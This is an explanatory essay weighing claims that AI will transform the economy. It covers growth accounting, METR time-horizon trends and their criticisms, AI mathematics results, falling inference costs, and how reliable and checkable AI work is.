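# Is the Excitement About AI Warranted? Capability Gains and Economic Impact over the Next Two Decades

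## What the excitement claims and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people ordinarily do by thinking, such as reading, writing, calculating and planning. The current wave of interest began in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat program built on a language model. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, then trained further to follow instructions. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a computer or a browser. For instance, a programmer can give an agent a faulty program, and the agent will read the files, change them and run the tests.

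Predictions of AI's effect on the economy vary enormously. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, says he expects ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. In the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), US government economists ask whether AI could bring a second "Great Divergence", the historians' name for the period when industrializing countries pulled far ahead of the rest in income, though they call the future impact uncertain. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published forecasts for the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. Forecasters whose numbers differ by a factor of 300 probably disagree about several things.

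### Six premises

The excitement combines six premises, which need separate evidence:

1. AI abilities are rising fast.
2. Higher ability means more useful work.
3. That work spreads through the economy.
4. The spread raises national output materially within twenty years.
5. AI able to do nearly all work would speed up economic growth itself.
6. Such AI could arrive within ten to thirty years.

None of these follows automatically from the one before. Researchers measure ability mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or scoring rules, but real jobs involve missing information, pressure from colleagues and accountability for mistakes. A useful tool may also spread slowly. In an example from AI Frontiers, a hospital that wants software to read medical images must still deal with device regulation, malpractice liability, insurers' reimbursement codes and state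 credentialing boards.

Wide use of AI may even leave national output about where it was. Turner (2025), a former head of Britain's financial regulator, gives the example of a law firm that uses AI to prepare a stronger case. If the opposing firm does the same, the contest intensifies but neither gains a lasting advantage. Turner sees the same contest in marketing, where rival companies aim ever more precise advertisements at the same customers. He still expects AI to bring very large benefits to human welfare. How widely the argument applies depends on how much of the economy consists of such contests. It fits litigation and advertising well but has little bearing on a factory that makes the same car with fewer hours of work.

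Others reject a later step in the chain. *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that large gains are plausible but growth many times faster than today's is not. A reader might also believe that AI able to do nearly all work will come soon, yet doubt that growth would take off, because they expect a bottleneck to remain, meaning a task or input that nobody can yet automate or expand and that limits what the rest can achieve.

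Excitement about AI can rest on any of three claims, each building on the one before. The modest claim is that AI is improving quickly, does useful work and will come into wide use. The strong claim is that it will also make countries noticeably richer within twenty years. The transformative claim is that, in addition, AI able to do nearly all work could arrive within ten to thirty years and would make economic growth faster. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, though writers use several competing definitions. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, similarly divide their scenarios into modest, substantial and extreme.

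A claim cannot be more probable than another claim it contains. Suppose each premise has an 80% chance of being true if all the earlier ones are true. The modest claim, with three premises, then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The strong claim comes out at 41% and the transformative claim at 26%, so both are more likely false than true even though each premise is likely.

However, the chain is a simplification. AI might have little effect on national output for two decades, then speed up growth abruptly once it can do nearly all work. Someone who expects this can doubt the strong claim and still accept the transformative one.

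### Measuring output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the usual measure of national output. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, in its glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, defines it as the value of the final goods and services produced within the country. "Final" means that statisticians subtract the inputs businesses use up, so the flour in a loaf of bread is not counted twice. Turner's law firms add so little to GDP for the same reason. When companies buy more legal work to fight each other, they are buying an input, and the value of the final products they sell need not change.

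GDP is also the sum of consumer spending, private investment, government spending, and exports minus imports. Building a data center therefore counts as investment, even if its AI never does anything useful. (Imported chips add nothing to GDP, because they are counted as investment and then subtracted as imports.) Excitement alone can raise GDP for a while, so GDP is a poor test of whether the excitement is warranted unless one also looks at productivity.

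The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures labor productivity as real output, meaning output adjusted for price changes, per hour worked. Total output is hours multiplied by output per hour, so its growth rate is roughly the growth of hours plus the growth of labor productivity. In a country where total hours hardly change, nearly all growth has to come from productivity. Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, describes productivity growth as essentially the speed limit on growth in material living standards.

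A productivity gain at one company does not by itself raise a country's GDP. If a company makes the same amount with half the hours of labor, its labor productivity doubles but GDP does not change. GDP rises when the company sells more, or when the workers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

Labor productivity has another weakness: it goes up whenever workers get more equipment, even if the equipment is no better than before. Total factor productivity (TFP) corrects for this by comparing output with all the labor and capital used. The textbook version writes output as

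Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is hours worked, α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital (about a third in many economies) and A is TFP. Dividing by hours and turning the result into growth rates gives

growth of Y/L = growth of A + α × growth of K/L.

If capital per hour grows by 3% a year and α is one third, labor productivity grows by 1% a year even without technical progress. Any growth beyond that is TFP growth. The difference matters for AI because companies are buying computing equipment on a very large scale, which can raise output per hour even if no one has found a better way of working.

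According to BLS, TFP indicates how far an economy can expand output without additional inputs. Economists use it to measure technical progress, but they calculate it as a remainder, so it also includes the effects of whatever they failed to count. Another BLS explanation gives the example of workers whose growing education, experience and skill make each hour more effective. TFP includes those improvements where statisticians cannot count them as inputs.

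All three measures capture office work poorly. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) point out in *Machines of mind* that statisticians sometimes value the output of cognitive work by assuming it is proportional to the labor used. Under that assumption, an economist who uses AI to write twice as many analyses in a day is counted as producing nothing extra. AI could therefore bring real benefits even if the statistics are unremarkable. Such statistics are harder to reconcile with the strong claim, because a large gain in national output should show up in the many industries where output is easier to count.

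### A richer economy or a faster-growing one

Enthusiasts often compare AI with electricity or the steam engine. Economists call such inventions general purpose technologies. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) defines them by three properties: many industries use them as an input, they have room for continuing technical improvement, and their improvement makes research and development in those industries more productive. The electric motor qualifies because factory owners could redesign whole plants around it, which they could not do with a better loom.

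The effect of an ordinary invention on productivity growth fades once everyone who wants it has it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, argue that the effect of a general-purpose technology lasts longer because each improvement in the core technology starts a new round of adoption and further invention. They expect the same of what they call inventions in the method of invention, which make research cheaper.

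Even a long-lasting boost to growth may not be permanent. Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, put the growth of US GDP per person since 1870 at about 1.9% a year. Average growth stayed remarkably steady over that period, even as the country adopted electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer. This may mean that an economy needs a great new technology every few decades just to keep growing at its usual pace. If so, AI could be as important as electricity without changing the long-run trend much. The comparison with electricity can therefore support the strong claim, but not, by itself, the transformative one.

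A level effect permanently raises output above what it would have been, but growth then returns to its old rate. A growth effect raises the growth rate itself, so the gap in output keeps widening.

Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek illustrate both effects with invented but plausible numbers. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and cognitive work accounts for 60% of the economy's value, total output rises by 18% (0.3 × 0.6). They spread this gain over ten years, on top of ordinary productivity growth of 1.5% a year. In a further scenario, AI also speeds up innovation, adding one percentage point to annual growth. Starting from 100, output after twenty years reaches about 135 without AI, 159 with the level effect alone and 193 with both effects. After forty years, it reaches 181, 214 and 317. The level effect raises output by 18% at both dates, while the combined gain grows from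 43% to 75%.

A level effect is hard to tell from a growth effect while it is happening. An 18% gain spread over ten years raises annual growth by about 1.7 percentage points over that decade. An economist in year eight would see a boom, but could not tell from the growth rate alone whether it would end in year ten.

The transformative claim requires something larger than either of these. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, describe two forms it could take in standard growth models. One is a permanent rise in the growth rate, like the one the Industrial Revolution brought, when world growth rose from near zero to over 2% a year. The other is a growth rate that keeps rising. The usual proposed cause is AI that improves AI.

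### Twenty years of compound growth

Small differences in annual growth rates lead to very large differences in output over time because growth compounds. An economy that grows at a rate g for T years multiplies its output by (1 + g)^T. The last column of the table applies this formula to an income of $50,000, assuming that population, prices and the distribution of income stay the same.

| Yearly growth | Output after 10 years | Output after 20 years | Time to double | $50,000 becomes, after 20 years |
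|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | × 1.2 | × 1.5 | 35 years | $74,000 |
| 3.5% | × 1.4 | × 2.0 | 20 years | $99,000 |
| 10% | × 2.6 | × 6.7 | 7 years | $336,000 |
| 30% | × 14 | × 190 | 2.6 years | $9.5 million |

Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect the US economy to grow 2.0% a year over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

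The 3.5% row is roughly the best outcome under the strong claim. Syverson estimates that past general-purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two. If AI added 1.5 points for the full twenty years and hours worked were unaffected, annual growth would rise from 2% to 3.5%, leaving the country about a third richer than it would otherwise have been. Smaller gains also matter. Syverson calculates that a lasting rise in productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% would make GDP per person 7% higher after ten years than it would be without the rise.

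Growth of 10% a year has no historical precedent in rich countries. Poorer countries, including China, have grown about that fast while catching up, but they could adopt existing technology. Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wondered in February 2026 whether AI could bring growth in the 10% range to the developed world. Syverson observes that some boosters talk of AI raising productivity growth by 5 to 10% a year, but that nobody has yet seen this across a whole economy.

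Growth of 30% a year is a common threshold for "explosive" growth. AEI takes it from the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who apply it to world GDP and describe it as ten times the historical rate. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites predictions of 30% or more in the coming decade, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness", and of "economic doublings" in the 2030s, from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. If output doubled every year for twenty years, it would grow more than a millionfold. Anyone who predicts such rates must either mean a short burst or explain where the energy and materials would come from.

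### What would count as evidence

The early premises are the easiest to check. Benchmarks are evidence of ability, and so is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The best evidence on usefulness comes from trials in which an employer gives AI to a randomly chosen group of workers and not to the rest. Surveys of firms and workers can track how widely AI is used if they distinguish daily use from trying it once. Studies of exposure instead estimate the share of tasks or jobs that AI could do or substantially speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them.

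AI's effect on national output is harder to measure, because nobody can observe the same country without AI. Economists have to compare productivity with an estimate of what it would otherwise have been, and rule out other causes of the difference. To forecast the next ten or twenty years, they must rely on models, whose results depend on how many tasks AI can take over and how much it saves on each. Acemoglu (2024), an economist at MIT and a prominent sceptic, thinks one can say something about the coming decade, because most of the effects must come from existing technologies and improvements to them. He thinks one can say basically nothing with confidence about what AI will do in 20 or 30 years. His view of the coming decade holds only if AI at the end of it resembles AI at the start, which Hassabis disputes.

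AI that does nearly all work does not exist yet, so no one can run a trial of it. The evidence on whether it would speed up growth comes from economic theory and the history of earlier accelerations. The evidence on its arrival comes from trends in AI ability and from forecasters, whose past record we can at least check. As an early sign, AI Frontiers proposes watching whether scientific output begins to rise with the amount of computing power rather than the number of researchers.

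Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he is always a little astounded when economists respond to talk of a new Industrial Revolution by asking where it is in the GDP figures. Current GDP is a fair test of predictions that AI would have produced large gains by now, but a weak test of the prediction that AI will take over most work in the 2030s, which implies little about this year's GDP. That prediction does imply that AI will handle longer and messier tasks each year and that research will speed up with it. If those things don't happen, the prediction should be given less credence well before its date arrives.

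## How fast AI abilities are growing

AI abilities have grown when a new model can do kinds of work that earlier models could not, including on problems absent from its training data. A higher benchmark score is evidence of such growth, but developers can raise the score more than the ability by training a model on questions much like those in the test. Scores also stop being informative when models get nearly every question right, at which point researchers call the benchmark saturated. If last year's best model got 96% right and this year's gets 98%, too few questions remain to tell whether the new model is slightly or vastly better, and some of those questions probably have faulty answer keys.

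*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) points out that benchmarks saturate more and more quickly and that no common scale connects them. A test hard enough to challenge the models of 2025 is far too hard for GPT-2, a model from 2019, so it cannot measure the gap between them. The paper therefore measures every task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the study, and its chart is probably the most widely cited evidence that AI is improving exponentially.

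### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score. The 2025 study used 170 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest is to pick the shell script (a file of commands for the computer) out of four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without breaking any of its functions.

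METR then pays skilled people, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to very slow attempts.

Next, each model attempts every task several times as an agent, and METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a score, the pass mark is roughly what a skilled person achieves.

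Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to its success rate against the logarithm of human time:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are the values that best fit the curve to the model's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.86, roughly typical of the models in the study, the curve gives a 64% chance of success on a one-hour task, 36% on a four-hour task and 20% on a ten-hour task.

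Two numbers cannot describe every pattern of results. METR (2026) acknowledges that a model can improve on very hard tasks but get a lower estimated horizon at 80% success, because the fitted curve gets flatter.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people do. People often misread the horizon as the time a model can work on its own. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

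### The doubling times so far

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at about 110 minutes, a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly twelve doublings in about six years. To estimate the pace from all the leading models, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date.

METR has since revised the measurements twice. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the set to 228 tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

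| Estimate | Models covered | Horizon doubles every | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | × 3.4 |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | × 3.6 |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | × 6.9 |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | × 17 |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | public models up to November 2026 | about 3.6 months (110 days) | × 10 |

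Progress since 2023 has clearly been faster than the average since 2019, but how much faster is less certain because it depends on the tasks used to measure it. On METR's old set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. It dropped to 131 days after METR added, removed and corrected tasks, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. For models since 2024, the November figure shows slower growth than the January figure, so the table provides no evidence that growth sped up further during 2026.

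The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026. That is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This is a rough estimate because it uses only two measurements, and METR made them on different tasks.

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The prediction is based on the limits of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for the ones that work. A developer can increase the computing used for this training very quickly while it is a small share of the total budget. Once the share is large, it can grow only about as fast as the budget itself. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when growth was still tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

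In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March the forecast already felt "much too conservative" to Cotra, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The November figure of 27 hours was close to the original guess.

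### From 27 hours to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours. Going from a 27-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one is a 74-fold increase, or about 6.2 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, this would take 22 months, so a model would reach a one-year horizon in the autumn of 2028. At the old pace of one doubling every 196 days, it would take 40 months, until early 2030.

The calculation assumes that growth continues at a constant rate, but past data cannot show whether it will. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four different curves to the January 2026 data. All four fit about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR defends the exponential on the grounds that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity, and that growth has shown no sign of leveling off. That is a fair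 reason to use the exponential as the default for a year or two, but it is weaker support for six more doublings, which would take the trend far beyond any task METR has measured.

Kwa and colleagues made a similar extrapolation in 2025. Their central estimate was that a model would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Starting from 27 hours, a model would now reach 167 hours in about September 2027 at the current pace and in April 2028 even at the old one, both before the interval begins. The interval was too narrow because it covered only noise in the data. Kwa and colleagues warned that most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend. They also estimated that if the pace of 2024 and 2025 lasted, a model would reach 167 hours in about 2027.

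The extrapolation to a working year also depends on how well the worker knows the project. METR times people who are new to the project, as a recent hire or freelancer would be. When METR gave contractors some problems from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. If that ratio held for long projects, 2,000 hours of a newcomer's work would correspond to 110 to 400 hours of an insider's, or roughly three to ten weeks. The ratio would probably shrink over a year as the newcomer learned the project, but a 2,000-hour horizon would still represent less than a year of an insider's work.

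Finally, METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's chart with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's reported horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

### Errors in the human times

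METR's scale is based on how long tasks take people. The January 2026 set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the other 26. The set also had few tasks that the newest models could not complete. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set.

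The November update adds much longer tasks because there were too few hard ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the lengths of these tasks are also estimates, so the update does less to address the complaint about timing.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published the same month, gives a better answer. It dropped METR's assumption that the human times are exactly known and calculated how errors in them would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. People differ widely in how long they take to do the same task, and a systematic error as large as that spread would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who tried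 a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time is more reliable because, if every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. With an error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, today's 27-hour horizon could really be 12 or 62 hours. But a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so it moves the extrapolated date of a one-year horizon by about four months at the current pace.

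An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people, and the published data cannot rule this out. If so, METR has underestimated how long the long tasks take, and horizons have grown faster than it reports.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also argues that METR's estimate of the pace is too slow. Because people also fail at long tasks, it compares a model's success rate with the human rate at each task length instead of with a fixed 50%. The length of the longest task on which the model is still more reliable than people then doubles every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months by METR's method over the same period. This measure is more sensitive to errors in the human data because it depends on how often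 people fail as well as how long they take, and METR has the least data on both for long tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a simplified version of METR's method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The trends were similarly exponential, though the horizons differed greatly between fields. A critic writing on the news site Transformer argues that these results are not independent confirmation, because annotators guessed how long tasks take humans in many of the other benchmarks, and AI companies train their models intensively for all of them. Guessed times could distort the horizons but are unlikely to create a steady exponential trend in so many fields. Training for the benchmarks is a stronger objection, because it could raise scores in every field at once.

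### Whether a doubling is always the same step

A more basic problem is that measuring how fast something grows requires a scale with equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer, and *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI ability has no such scale. Someone who gets six out of ten on a math test is probably better at math than someone who gets four, but is not 50% better.

How fast AI seems to be improving depends on the scale used to measure it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of about twelve. If each extra hour were an equal step in ability, that one release would have added more than all earlier AI research. On a logarithmic scale, the same release was a little over one doubling, much like many earlier releases. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number much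 as an IQ test does, has risen in a fairly straight line. Lewis thinks the steep curve and the straight line show essentially the same progress on two different scales, and that no fact settles which scale is right.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found evidence that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Using results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks, Fithian estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI without assuming a straight-line relationship. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

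This probably explains some of the acceleration after 2023. METR puts that year's GPT-4 models at under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at 60 minutes, so the leading models were crossing the easy stretch during that period. It cannot explain the growth since then, from one hour to 27 hours, because all of that growth lies beyond the easy stretch.

The horizon in hours is thus growing exponentially, but this does not mean that AI is getting exponentially more intelligent. Hours may be the more useful measure for economic questions anyway, since employers pay for working time. However, Lewis's argument does weaken the extrapolation. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours requires much more ability than going from one hour to two, there is no particular reason to expect both doublings to take 3.6 months.

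It also weakens claims of acceleration that rest on agreement between measures. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the measures it examined. Lewis replies that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so different measures can share the same distortion. Epoch AI notes that these three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can easily check answers in both subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work. METR's own update is consistent with this. Models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful.

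### Evidence from mathematics

Mathematics scores also show AI abilities growing, and they do not depend on how long tasks take people. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult math problems. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, fourteen months after its launch. The two scores are not strictly comparable because of the revision, but it can hardly explain a difference of more than 90 points.

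Unsolved problems can still measure AI progress after models reach the top scores on existing tests, and they have no answer key that could leak into the training data. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

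By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Roughly, the conjecture held that if a transformation built from polynomials can be undone near every point, a single polynomial transformation undoes it everywhere. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

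In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

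Experts had worked on these problems for decades, so the solutions are strong evidence that the best models can now do things earlier models could not. They are weaker evidence about typical performance, because companies announce the problems their models solve but rarely say how many they tried. The problems also come from a field where anyone can check an answer, so the solutions show progress on harder problems more than progress in new subjects.

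### The falling cost of a given ability

Progress also makes existing abilities cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, explain that they looked for the cheapest way, at successive dates, to reach a particular score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. They estimate that the price has fallen six times as fast as that of computing and four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing.

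The main example is a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. A reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could answer 75% of the questions correctly for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, calculates this as a roughly 725-fold decline, equivalent to about 80-fold a year. This case is unusually favorable. At the average rate, the price would have fallen about 47-fold over 18 months.

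The trend matters economically because AI can already do many tasks for which it is still too expensive. At the average rate, a task that costs $1,000 to do with AI today would cost about $77 next year and $6 the year after. But the estimate covers only tests with checkable answers, and developers have had years to train small, cheap models to do well on them. The cost of using AI for everyday work may therefore have fallen more slowly than the cost of reaching a given test score.

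## Whether higher test scores mean more useful work

AI does economically useful work when an employer would accept the result without redoing it. Benchmarks usually apply a different standard. In SWE-bench, for example, models fix real bugs in open-source software, and a program then tests the code. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the people who maintain such software rejected half of the fixes that had passed the tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. METR also found that AI performance is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

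Higher test scores could bring more useful work, as long as the number of acceptable results also rises. But a model may fail too often for an employer to rely on it, or produce work that nobody can check quickly. The test may also leave out context that the real job depends on.

### How often a model has to succeed

The best public models have a 27-hour horizon only at a 50% success rate. Few employers would accept bookkeeping that was wrong half the time, so they need to know how long a task can be if the model has to succeed 80% or 99% of the time.

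The simplest assumption is that a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

probability of success = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the horizon at 50%. The middle column of the table applies this rule to a 27-hour horizon. The last column instead uses METR's S-shaped curve with a typical slope (β = 0.86).

| Success rate required | Longest task if failure is equally likely every minute | Longest task on METR's curve |
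|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 95% | 2 hours | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes |

Real models have done worse than the simple rule predicts. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's shortform*, whereas the rule gives 44 minutes at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 fell further short, with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes against the rule's 93, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. The headline 50% horizon more than doubled from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, but the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes.

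The next model made up much of the difference. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded on 94% of tasks that take people between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours. Its true 80% horizon was therefore probably more than an hour. METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends over the long run, and it expects the same at higher success rates.

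Nobody has measured a 99% horizon, because it would take a large number of very short tasks and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. The limited evidence suggests that models still fail occasionally even on easy work. Opus 4.6 had a 98% success rate on 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, which means it failed about one time in 50. The simple rule implies that a model with its 12-hour horizon should fail less than one time in 200, though a couple of faulty tasks could explain the difference.

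The rule is too optimistic because models do not fail at random. GPT-5 had mixed results on a third of the tasks near its horizon, and trying again would help only with those. Even unlimited attempts would therefore raise its success rate on all tasks near its horizon from about 50% to only 67%. But an employer who learns which tasks the model can do, and gives it only those, will see far fewer failures than the 50% figure suggests.

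### When half the attempts can fail

In May 2026, METR's chart showed a new model succeeding 50% of the time on tasks that take people 16 hours. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar. He regards reliability as the key problem with generative AI and thinks a chart of 50% success does not address it at all. Forecasters had worried that the model was too good for METR's tasks to measure, but Marcus replied that the same tasks would still be hard enough if METR required 80% or 95% success.

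A reader replied below the essay that a 50% success rate can be transformative if a person checks the work before it goes out, because the user can keep the good results and throw away the rest. The reader thought the same rate would be a disaster if the output went straight to a customer, and put the rate needed there at between 95% and 99.9%.

A little algebra shows when the reply holds. Suppose a task takes a person T hours and checking the AI's attempt takes c hours. The AI succeeds with probability p, and the person does the task from scratch whenever it fails. The expected time is

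c + (1 − p) × T

so the AI saves time if c is less than p × T. At 50% success, a 27-hour task is worth giving to the AI as long as checking takes less than 13.5 hours. If checking takes two hours, the expected time falls from 27 hours to 15.5. But for a 20-minute task that takes 15 minutes to check, the same success rate raises the expected time to 25 minutes. The AI would have to succeed more than 75% of the time to be any help.

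Mathematics is the extreme case of easy checking. When a computer can verify every step of a proof, a model that fails 99 times out of 100 may still be very valuable. Lewis makes the same point about scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero would be transformative. Some jobs are at the other extreme, because judging the result takes nearly as much skill and time as producing it. The formula also assumes that the checker catches every bad result. One missed error in a contract or a dosage can outweigh everything the AI saved on the others.

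### Work that is slow to judge

Developers, like employers, have difficulty checking some kinds of work. Reinforcement learning works only if they can quickly tell which of a model's attempts are good. Automated tests can check code within seconds, but a research group may need a year to find out whether it chose the right question. Models therefore get the least training on the work that users find hardest to check.

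The AI-designed tests that METR's staff found useless in November 2026 were this kind of work. In another of the update's tasks, according to Newsroom America, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

There was some progress, however. METR describes the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. If the staff still found no design useful, the bar is presumably set below usefulness. Ratings like these can show that models are improving, but they don't give a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update with Kinniment and colleagues, expects that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish.

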